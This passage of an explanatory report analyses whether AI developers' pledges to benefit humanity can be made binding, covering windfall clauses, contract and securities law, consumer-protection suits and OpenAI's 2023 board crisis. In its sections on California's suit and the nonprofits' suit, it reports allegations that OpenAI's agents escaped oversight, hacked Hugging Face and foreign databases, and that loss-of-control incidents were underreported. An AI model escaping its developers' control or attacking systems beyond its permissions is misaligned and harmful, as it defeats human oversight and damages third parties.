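The amount depends on the company's annual pre-tax profits as a share of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested four illustrative brackets. As in an income tax, each rate applies only to the profits inside its bracket. The table applies these rates to a developer with $3 trillion in annual pre-tax profits, taking GWP as $120 trillion, roughly its present level.

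| Profits as a share of GWP | Profits in this bracket | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $1,080 billion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1,800 billion | 20% | $360 billion |
| Above 10% | $0 | 50% | $0 |
| Total | $3,000 billion | | $370.8 billion |

The developer would owe about 12% of its profits, or $46 for each of the world's eight billion people. It would owe a new amount every year.

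In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues found that only one company, the oil producer Saudi Aramco, had profits above 0.1% of gross world product (GWP), and that no company in history had passed 1%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has since passed 0.1%. OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing at their present profits. The bracket with the 1% payment rate is there partly to create a habit of paying, since a company that had paid small sums for years would find it harder to argue later that it never meant the clause to be binding.

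O'Keefe and colleagues tied the brackets to GWP so that the clause would still make sense in a much larger economy. But this means the thresholds also rise with any growth that AI causes. If GWP tripled to $360 trillion, the developer with $3 trillion of profits would owe only $26.4 billion.

The clause also depends on one company making most of the money. A single developer with profits of $10 trillion would owe about $1.77 trillion. Ten developers with profits of $1 trillion each would owe $8.8 billion apiece, or $88 billion in total, about a twentieth as much. OpenAI said it dropped its profit cap because the number of AGI companies was growing, and that growth would also weaken a windfall clause.

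### Whether directors may lawfully sign

Directors of an ordinary corporation must act in its best interests, so shareholders might object to a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that Delaware law permits such a promise. The state's corporations may make charitable donations, and courts review those donations under the deferential business judgment rule. Directors can justify a gift by pointing to uncertain benefits such as goodwill.

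Delaware courts also require a corporate gift to be reasonable. As a guide, they use the limit on federal tax deductions for such gifts, 10% of a company's taxable income, but they have not applied it strictly. In *Sullivan v. Hammer* (1990), shareholders objected to Occidental Petroleum's gifts to a museum for the art collection of the company's chief executive, Armand Hammer. One side valued the gifts at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%. The Court of Chancery approved a settlement that let the gifts stand, without deciding which figure was right, and Delaware's Supreme Court upheld it. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which an American court had struck down a corporate gift.

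A payment under the windfall clause could be well above 10% of profits, but O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors make it. They compared the promise to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at about $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from those options. That would have been absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but the options were worth far less when the board granted them.

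The paper estimated the expected cost for a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year back to 2019, those payments would total about $65 billion, so a 1% chance of owing them has an expected cost of $649 million. That would be a large gift but not an unthinkable one, since it is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash.

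That estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions. If the same payments had a 10% chance of starting in ten years, the same method would give an expected cost of about $170 billion. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation makes a 1% chance by 2060 look low, although it does not mean that investors expect profits of more than 1% of GWP, which would be $1.2 trillion a year. The legal argument for signing was therefore much easier to make in 2020 than it is now. However, OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors have more freedom to sign than those of the ordinary corporations O'Keefe and colleagues had in mind.

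The time limit on lawsuits would also protect a signed clause. Shareholders normally have about three years to challenge a breach of directors' duties, and under Delaware case law that period starts when the company signs the contract, not each time it makes a payment. A shareholder who waited for the windfall before suing would probably be too late, as Musk was when he sued OpenAI.

### What would make the promise binding

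The developer would contract with a "distributor", an organization that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. If the distributor promised something in return, such as setting up programs and publicizing the developer's gifts, the clause would be an ordinary contract.

Even without such an exchange, a court might enforce the clause as a promised donation. Under the second Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, a charity can enforce a promised gift without proving it relied on the promise. Courts in California and New York still look for some action in response to the promise, such as Allegheny College agreeing to create a scholarship fund for Mary Johnston. O'Keefe and colleagues thought that setting up a distributor would be enough.

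They sketched three kinds of distributor:

- A global fund would employ experts to find the projects that do the most for human welfare.
- A Windfall Trust would hold the money for every living person as an equal beneficiary.
- An "AI for Good" fund would pay teams to apply AI to shared international goals, such as ending hunger.

On paper, a windfall clause comes closer to meeting the four conditions of an enforceable promise than any pledge OpenAI or Anthropic has made. The developer owes an amount that an accountant can calculate, the distributor has standing to sue, and a court can order payment. The developer also can't change the terms without the distributor's consent.

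How well a contract protects the promise from amendment depends on the distributor, because the developer and the distributor can change or end the contract by agreement. OpenAI and Microsoft once had a term that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The term appeared to end in April 2026, according to Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). The companies could drop it by agreement, without a court striking it down. An independent charity would have much less reason to release a developer from a debt. But if the developer chose the charity's directors, or the same people sat on both boards, the promise would be easy to weaken.

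### Whether members of the public could sue

The farmer would not be a party to the clause, so she could sue the developer only as a third-party beneficiary, an outsider whom the parties intended to benefit. California's Supreme Court held in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019) that an outsider can sue only if the contract would in fact benefit her, a motivating purpose of the parties was to provide that benefit, and letting her sue fits the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations.

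She could probably meet the first two if the clause promised an equal payment to everyone, but the third would be difficult. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), several companies had taken federal money and promised to train and hire unemployed people in East Los Angeles. When they failed to provide the jobs, residents who would have qualified for them sued. California's Supreme Court held that the residents could not enforce the promise, because the government had meant to improve the neighborhood as a whole, not to give each resident a claim. Courts are stricter about government contracts than private ones, but a judge could easily reason the same way about a clause meant to benefit humanity.

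Her case would be even weaker if the money went to a fund that chose its own projects, because she would have no definite share and the fund might never spend anything in her country.

The parties could settle the matter by writing her right to sue into the contract. In English law, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract says so and identifies the outsider by name, class or description. "Every living person" is arguably a class. But a developer would have good reason to refuse a clause that let eight billion people sue it, and commercial contracts often expressly exclude such rights. In the example above, she would also be suing over $46, so she would need a lawyer willing to represent a very large group.

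As a beneficiary of the Windfall Trust, she could in principle sue the trustees if they mismanaged the money or failed to collect it. No other existing or proposed arrangement at OpenAI or Anthropic would give her this right. It is uncertain whether a court would accept such a trust, and O'Keefe and colleagues left the question for later. In *McPhail v Doulton* (1970), an English judge gave "all the residents of Greater London" as an example of a group that might be too wide for a workable trust, and humanity is about 900 times larger.

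### How a developer could avoid paying

A company might try to avoid paying by moving its profits to a subsidiary or another country, as many do to reduce their taxes. O'Keefe and colleagues thought careful drafting could prevent most of this. The parent company would sign, and the clause would count the profits of every company the parent controls, wherever those profits are earned. Paying the money to shareholders first would not work either, because a company has to allow for its debts before it pays dividends.

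Selling the technology is a more serious problem. O'Keefe and colleagues replied that the sale price would count as profit, so the distributor would receive its share. That works if the buyer pays the full value of a windfall that is already certain. Suppose a developer sells a promising but unfinished system for $500 billion to a company that has not signed such a contract. If the whole price counted as profit, the developer would owe 1% of everything above $120 billion, or $3.8 billion. If the buyer then earned $3 trillion a year from the system, the buyer would owe nothing.

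The distributor could sue over such a sale, but would have trouble proving its loss. Once a windfall has arrived, the formula fixes the amount and the distributor can claim it as a debt. Before then, a judge would have to value the chance of one. A 5% chance of a single $370.8 billion payment would be worth about $18.5 billion, and a 0.1% chance about $371 million. English courts award nothing for a chance that is only remote speculation.

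Directors can defend signing the clause by arguing that a windfall is very unlikely, but the less likely a windfall is, the less the distributor can recover if the company breaks the contract early.

A court would probably consider damages enough, even if the distributor preferred an order making the developer keep its promise, because the developer has promised money. English courts also won't order a company to break its contract with a buyer who acted in good faith, so the distributor might not be able to get the technology once it has been sold.

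Even after a windfall, a developer might expect to save money by breaking the contract. If it owed $370.8 billion and thought it had a 70% chance of defeating the claim, its expected cost of refusing to pay would be about $111 billion plus lawyers' fees. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged that such a company would be among the most powerful organizations in the world. It might find loopholes, overwhelm the distributor in court, or bribe and threaten officials. They proposed requiring the developer to pay the distributor's legal fees and give the distributor access to any AI that would help the developer win the case.

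### Doubts under English law and proposed repairs

*England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal study that a law student shelved in 2023, found few obstacles to signing a windfall clause in England but serious ones to enforcing it. The most serious was that the remedies might be too weak to make the contract enforceable in practice. English courts have also traditionally resisted reading a general duty of good faith into contracts, so a developer that followed the clause's wording but defeated its purpose might do better in an English court than in an American one. Choosing another country's law would help more with good faith than with damages, because the rules on remedies are similar across common-law countries.

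Drafters could partly fix these problems by stating the clause's purpose at the beginning, banning particular ways of avoiding it, and requiring the developer to warn the distributor before selling or licensing important technology. The distributor would then have time to ask for an injunction before an innocent buyer acquired any rights.

A panel of experts, rather than a judge, could value the lost chance, though the developer would want sceptics on the panel. The parties could also state in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation, but an English court might treat the resulting damages as an unlawful penalty.

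A better solution is to promise shares instead of cash. Courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something the other side cannot buy elsewhere, such as a special class of shares. Ordinary shares in a listed company like Anthropic would not qualify, because anyone can buy them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested giving the distributor bonds that turn into shares when the company earns a windfall. The distributor would already hold the bonds, so the company would have less left to withhold. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant works a little like this, but Anthropic's board can decline to add shares to its public benefit fund as the company grows.

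Share-based payments would also make it easier for a signatory to raise money. Investors might avoid a company that owed up to half of its extra profits to charity. If the distributor held ordinary shares, the company could sell new investors preferred shares with a prior claim to the profits. But the public would then be paid after those investors, as OpenAI's nonprofit was under the profit cap.

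### When competing companies would sign

A company that signs a windfall clause alone may put itself at a disadvantage. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses game theory to find when rivals would gain by signing together. It adapts an existing model of an AI race, in which each company can sacrifice safety for speed and the fastest company wins. The winner's chosen safety level s, between 0 and 1, is the probability that the world avoids disaster. A disaster leaves every company with nothing.

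The model has a measure of rivalry, e, for how bad a company thinks it is to lose the race compared with a disaster. If e is 0.5, a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster. When the companies know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1,

where Δ is its lead over the second company. With a lead of 0.2 and rivalry of 0.5, s is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

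Now suppose that all the companies agree to donate a share τ of the prize to good causes. Let d be the value a company loses when it donates a dollar instead of keeping it. If d is 0.2, the company values a donated dollar at 80 cents. The prize is then worth 1 − τd to the winner, and the effective level of rivalry falls to

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

If τ is 0.5 and d is 0.2, the prize is worth 0.9 instead of 1, and rivalry falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. The leader now chooses a safety level of 0.72, because losing the race is less bad for it. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.9 × 0.72, or about 0.65, even though it will give away half the prize.

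Bova and colleagues found that in their main example, with two companies in a moderately dangerous race, both would gain by pledging the whole prize as long as d was no more than about 0.4. Companies had more reason to sign when the race was more dangerous, for example because it had more competitors. They often still had reason to sign after learning who was ahead. The main exception was a leader so far ahead that it would have been completely safe anyway, so the clause would only cost it money.

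These results depend heavily on how much companies value donations. With d at 0.4, a company has to think that giving away its whole prize is at least 60% as good as keeping it. Some founders might think so, but few investors would. If a company cares only about its own profits, d is 1 and, under the formula, rivalry doesn't change, so signing would cost money without making anyone safer.

The model also assumes that the winner will pay. Bova and colleagues showed that companies would seldom want to leave the agreement during the race, when it still makes them safer. After the race, the winner has the profits and the danger has passed, so the winner has no reason to pay unless a court or public opinion forces it to.

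Finally, the clause in the model takes effect only if every competitor signs. This condition stops companies from leaving the sacrifice to others, but it also means a single refusal keeps the clause from taking effect. It may also attract the attention of competition authorities. *England & Wales & Windfalls* warned that a publicized, industry-wide agreement could count as an unlawful arrangement between competitors, which would make the clause void in English law. The paper described this as unlikely but advised signatories not to urge their rivals to join, even though the model depends on them doing so.

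*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a similar result for two companies deciding when to deploy AGI. If they split the prize equally, neither has a reason to deploy early. But in that model the shared money goes to the losing company, so a contract of this kind could make the race safer without sending anything to the public.

### Whether any developer has signed

In May 2020, AABoyles posted the question *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (AABoyles, 2020) on the forecasting website Metaculus, with a deadline of January 1, 2025. The final forecast was 1%, and no major AI company had committed by the deadline. No developer has publicly announced signing a windfall clause since. The closest any came was OpenAI's former profit cap, which O'Keefe and colleagues cited as a precedent.

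O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies would become less willing to sign as the prospect of a windfall grew clearer. That may partly explain why developers have not signed, though they did not sign in 2020 either, when they could have expected the promise to cost them little.

### Taxes and public stakes as alternatives

A government can tax a developer without its consent. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) surveyed proposals to tax capital, computing power and robots, among other things, and favored using such taxes to give people an income or a share of capital. But a national tax normally benefits people abroad only if the government that collects it chooses to send them money.

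The most far-reaching American proposal would also limit its annual payments to Americans, although its sponsor, Senator Bernie Sanders, argued that AI is built on "the collective knowledge of humanity" (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). His bill, introduced in June 2026, would create a fund to give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The transfer would be compulsory, and a Congressional Research Service report warned that companies or shareholders could challenge it under the Constitution (IANS, *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies*, 2026).

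OpenAI's own proposals would depend on consent and keep the money in the United States. The company offered to donate 1% to 5% of its equity to a fund for American citizens, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Altman also suggested that every leading AI company give 5% to US funds, as Moon (2026) relayed in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* a stake. Chen (2026), in *US officials explore an AI dividend for American households*, described officials' interest in using public stakes to benefit American citizens.

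There is a good argument for sharing a windfall with people outside the country that taxes it. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) points out that an AI company's value may depend on workers, data, natural resources and public research in many countries, so the taxing country does not have the only legitimate claim. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) notes that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called for a global fund for AI. Such a fund could reach people in poor countries, but only if governments or companies agreed to pay into it.

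So the only compulsory proposals are national. A tax that many countries agreed to collect and share could be both compulsory and global. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that a well-designed one should replace the windfall clause, but they did not expect it to be politically possible soon. Without such a tax, the farmer's government could try to tax what a developer earns in her country, but a developer earns very little where few people can afford its products.

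## Can consumer protection or securities law turn the pledges into duties?

A company can break the law by misleading the public, even without a contract. Regulators and state attorneys general can sue over false statements to consumers, and investors can sue over false statements that cost them money. But they have to show that the statement was untrue or misleading, which is much easier for a developer's description of its safety tests than for its promise to benefit humanity. The three main cases of late 2026 concern safety and harm, and none is known to rest on that promise.

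### False statements without a contract

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has used the same basic test for deception since 1983. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect which products they buy or how they use them. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

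Only the FTC can enforce section 5, and it usually seeks an order to stop the deception. A company that disobeys such an order can owe more than $50,000 for each violation. Refunds have been harder to get since *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), in which the Supreme Court ended the agency's usual way of obtaining them. The FTC mainly has power over for-profit businesses, so it can pursue OpenAI Group and Anthropic, but probably not the OpenAI Foundation.

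California's Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is fraudulent in this sense if it is likely to deceive the public.

*Kasky v. Nike* (2002) is the closest precedent for a promise about people who aren't customers. Critics had accused Nike of mistreating workers in its suppliers' Asian factories. Nike replied in press releases and letters that the workers earned, on average, double the local minimum wage and got free meals. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued, alleging that such statements were false. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate, but California's Supreme Court held that the state's false advertising laws could apply because the company was making factual claims about its own business to potential customers. Nike settled in 2003 and paid $1.5 million to a group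 that monitors factories.

Kasky was able to sue Nike without claiming that it had harmed him because California's Unfair Competition Law then let anyone sue on behalf of the public. The state's voters ended that in 2004, and a private plaintiff must now have lost money or property because of the practice being challenged. The attorney general and local prosecutors can still sue without showing a loss.

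### Why "benefits all of humanity" is hard to prove false

Courts reject claims based on puffery, which is praise or aspiration too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. "The best coffee in town" is puffery, but "grown without pesticides" is a factual claim that someone can check. In a 2017 case against Hewlett-Packard, investors complained that the company had promoted its high ethical standards while its chief executive was breaking them. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the company because a code of ethics is aspirational.

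To establish that a promise was false, the plaintiff generally has to show that the company did not intend to keep it when making it. Breaking the promise later is not enough on its own. The table applies these rules to four statements by developers.

| Statement | What would show that it was false or misleading |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Perhaps proof that its leaders never meant to pursue this |
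| The OpenAI Foundation will spend $25 billion, with no deadline | Proof that it did not intend to spend the money when it announced the plan |
| Anthropic has committed 5% of its shares to a fund, if stockholders approve | Proof that it never meant to ask them, or to supply the shares |
| OpenAI tests experimental models under constant oversight | Records of tests that nobody was monitoring |

The FTC is stricter about vague claims in environmental marketing. Its *Green Guides* warn companies against unqualified claims such as "eco-friendly", because consumers may read into them many specific benefits that the company cannot prove. The agency could take the same approach to "benefits all of humanity" and ask OpenAI for its evidence. It would still have to show that the phrase mattered to consumers, and probably few people choose a chatbot because they admire its maker's mission.

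### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became public on September 30, 2026, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). Two weeks later, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency had subpoenaed both companies. Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and covered marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

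The agency is looking for possible violations of consumer protection law. It has not announced a complaint against either company, so it has yet to specify any false statement or ask for a remedy. The request for marketing materials could cover claims about benefiting humanity, but the reported focus is on safety and consumer harm.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's suit of November 16, 2026 brings claims under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which is interference with rights that a whole community shares. The nuisance claim does not depend on what OpenAI told anyone.

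The deception claim is that OpenAI's assurances did not match its conduct. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but that in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, it ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. OpenAI also admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A judge can check these claims against logs and emails. The statements that California calls misleading at the start of its complaint are about monitoring and containment, not OpenAI's mission.

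California is asking for orders to end the unlawful practices and the nuisance, the surrender of any resulting profits, and restitution, which means returning money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained. It also wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The total depends on how a judge counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each defendant, the maximum would be $400,000. If a million people each received a misleading assurance, and each assurance counted the same way, it would be $5 billion. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court accepted the second kind of counting when it upheld about $302 million in penalties for the deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, based on the number of individual communications.

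The suit is at an early stage. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson added that OpenAI had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

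Other states have brought similar cases. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, partly under its own deceptive-practices law, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses them of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe.

At least one private suit has cited OpenAI's mission. In a complaint for Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user, Tech Justice Law (2025) described OpenAI's nonprofit as the parent that set "the core safety mission it ultimately betrayed". The mission helps explain why the nonprofit is a defendant, but the case is about a defective product, and Brooks can sue because he says the product harmed him.

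### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

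The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on the Unfair Competition Law and also describe the companies' conduct as a public nuisance. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they call five practices unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing AGI or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control.

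The nonprofits are using the companies' own warnings against them, not trying to enforce a promise. One such warning is Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". If the nonprofits won on AGI, OpenAI could not build the technology that its mission says will benefit everyone. That would serve the mission if the mission means preventing catastrophe, but it would leave no AGI profits to share.

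To establish standing, the four nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), so long as the organization spent the resources on its existing mission and not on preparing the lawsuit. The nonprofits may therefore have standing. Persuading a judge to halt an industry will be much harder, especially as no American law expressly bans developing AGI. By November 13, no judge had ruled on the case and no defendant had filed a response.

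### Securities law and Anthropic's prospectus

Securities law protects people who buy and sell investments. Under Rule 10b-5, an investor can recover losses caused by a company's false or misleading statement about an important fact, if the company knew it was false or was reckless about it. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public, and investors who sue under it generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Neither provision requires a minimum holding, unlike a stockholder's suit over a public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests. But an investor must have bought shares to sue under Section 11, and bought or sold them to sue under Rule 10b-5, so the farmer has no claim.

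Even investors might recover nothing if a company lied about how much it gave away. If Anthropic reported that its Public Benefit Fund had given $10 billion to poor households when it had given only $1 billion, the statement would be specific and false. But investors normally have to show that the share price fell when the truth came out, and here they would learn that the company had $9 billion more than they thought, so the price might rise. If the scandal did lower the price, the company would pay damages to shareholders, not to the households that never got the money.

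On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic tells buyers about its mission and its balancing duty, warning them that directors may choose something other than the highest profit. If Anthropic later gave up $2 billion in sales to delay a dangerous model, a shareholder would find it hard to claim that the company had hidden this possibility. The disclosure protects Anthropic from its shareholders, but it does not oblige the company to spend any money on its mission, and it gives the public nothing to enforce.

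Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the prospectus describes such harms only as possible costs to Anthropic, not as harms to the people who would suffer them. He proposed that the company also file a "Public Risk Statement" about those people. It would not entitle them to compensation, but a regulator could check its specific claims.

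Warning investors that a problem could happen does not protect a company if the problem has already happened. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, the Ninth Circuit let investors sue because the company had warned of privacy failures in general terms after finding one in its social network. A listed AI company that warned of agents escaping, without mentioning that some already had, could face a similar claim.

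### What a non-customer could claim

The maize farmer could not sue under the FTC Act, because only the FTC can enforce it. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, she could sue only if she had lost money or property because of the practice she was challenging. If AI lowers the price of her maize, the technology causes her loss, and she would suffer it even if the developer had never promised to benefit humanity.

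She would have a better argument if a developer had promised something specific. Suppose it announced free rain forecasts for her district starting in March, she cancelled a paid forecast because of the announcement, and the developer had never planned to provide the service. She would have lost money by relying on a false statement. But a private plaintiff under this law can get only an order to stop the practice or the return of money the defendant took from the plaintiff. The developer took nothing from her, so she would have to seek damages under another law, such as fraud.

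A charity that advises smallholders might be able to sue if it had to divert staff to correct a developer's false claims. But it too could at most get a court order to end the deception.

Living abroad does not exclude her from the FTC's protection, because the FTC Act has expressly covered foreign victims of deceptive conduct in the United States since 2006. California's suit might also help her indirectly. The state says OpenAI's agents attacked foreign government databases that hold health information, so an order to contain the agents could protect people who have never used ChatGPT. Any penalties would be split between the state and San Francisco.

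Regulators can stop a company from making false statements much more easily than they can make it share its gains. If a court found that OpenAI had exaggerated how widely it shared its gains, it could order the company to correct its claims. OpenAI could comply by publishing accurate figures, even if they showed that it had shared very little. A settlement could go further, since the parties can agree to terms that a judge might not impose. Nike's payment to the factory monitors is a small example, but Nike had to agree to it.

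### Whether liability leads companies to promise less

These laws give a cautious company a reason to avoid specific promises. A company could be sued over "We will spend $1 billion in low-income countries by 2030", but almost certainly not over "we want everyone to benefit". OpenAI made the mission statement in its tax filings harder to contradict when it removed "safely" and the clause on wide and even distribution, though there is no evidence that it removed them for fear of lawsuits.

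Saying nothing is often even safer for a developer. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot use the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements to sue over a pure omission, meaning one that doesn't make any other statement misleading. A developer that publishes no figures on poor countries therefore avoids the risk of publishing false ones, and investors can't sue under that part of the rule over the omission alone.

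Companies may also become less frank about danger. Chakravorti noted that Anthropic told investors its public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation". The four nonprofits did this less than three weeks after Anthropic filed the prospectus. Commenting on the filing, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic could have been trying to reassure investors or limit its liability, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

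Developers also have reasons to be specific. Customers and employees may not believe a company that offers only slogans, and a company that is selling shares must disclose important risks. A legislature can also require disclosure. In 2025 California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and forbids materially false statements about them. It has no similar requirement for how they share their gains. A law that made developers publish their prices, free services and gifts by country would give regulators claims to check, but a developer could still truthfully report zero for the farmer's country.

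## What has happened when a mission and commercial pressure conflicted?

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its strongest power by dismissing the chief executive. He was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him were losing their seats. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had a contract that put an independent board in charge of its social mission, but by January 2026 its parent company had left that board with no independent directors. Some Danish foundations, however, have controlled large companies for generations.

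### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit had six directors. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked for the company. The outsiders were Helen Toner, a policy researcher, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. Because the nonprofit controlled the business, a majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor. On November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

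Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote and heard the news shortly before the public did. Within three days it offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept Microsoft's offer unless the board resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, since OpenAI had been arranging for staff to sell some of their holdings in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal in doubt.

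According to the letter, the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This was a fair reading of OpenAI's documents, although it sounded reckless to employees. Investors had signed contracts that put the mission ahead of profit, and under the Charter OpenAI could succeed by helping someone else build AGI.

Late on November 21, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. The departing directors won two concessions. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at once, and OpenAI agreed to an outside review of what had happened. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

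### Legal power and practical power

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review, and OpenAI published only a summary. As Stokel-Walker noted, the firm found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. It also concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, though Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Nobody went to court to dispute the directors' power to dismiss him.

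In practice, OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman but could not make anyone work for his successor. If they had refused to reinstate him, the nonprofit would still have controlled a company with valuable models, but almost everyone who knew how to improve them might have left. Microsoft already had a license to much of the technology and could have continued the work with the same people, outside the nonprofit's control.

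Witnesses in Musk's 2026 trial gave more detail about why the directors acted. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026), Toner testified that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and gave this as one example of a wider resistance to oversight. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that Mira Murati, the technology chief who briefly replaced Altman, described him as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". In testimony quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Altman denied misleading anyone in the company and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whom to believe.

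Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Yet the directors still had no explanation ready that would persuade the staff when they acted, and Murati, their choice of interim chief executive, soon supported Altman's return. Better preparation might have changed the result. The board would have had a stronger position if it had published its evidence on the first day and told Microsoft and senior staff in advance, though the staff would still have had reason to protect their holdings.

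The directors did not accuse Altman of putting profit first, and the employees wrote that the board was undermining the mission, which some of them probably believed. The crisis was therefore not a straightforward defeat of the mission by money. But honest reporting to the board matters to any mission, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't check whether the company is serving humanity. The crisis is good evidence that staff and investors can defeat a lawful dismissal, and weaker evidence about how OpenAI's board would have fared in a dispute over prices, profits or a dangerous model.

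A former OpenAI employee named Campbell testified that the company became less focused on research and more focused on commercial products during her years there (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The change was gradual, with no single decision for the board to veto.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent of Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. As part of the sale, DeepMind's founders reportedly secured an ethics board and a promise that their technology would not have military uses. They then spent years negotiating for more independence, but never got the protective structure they wanted.

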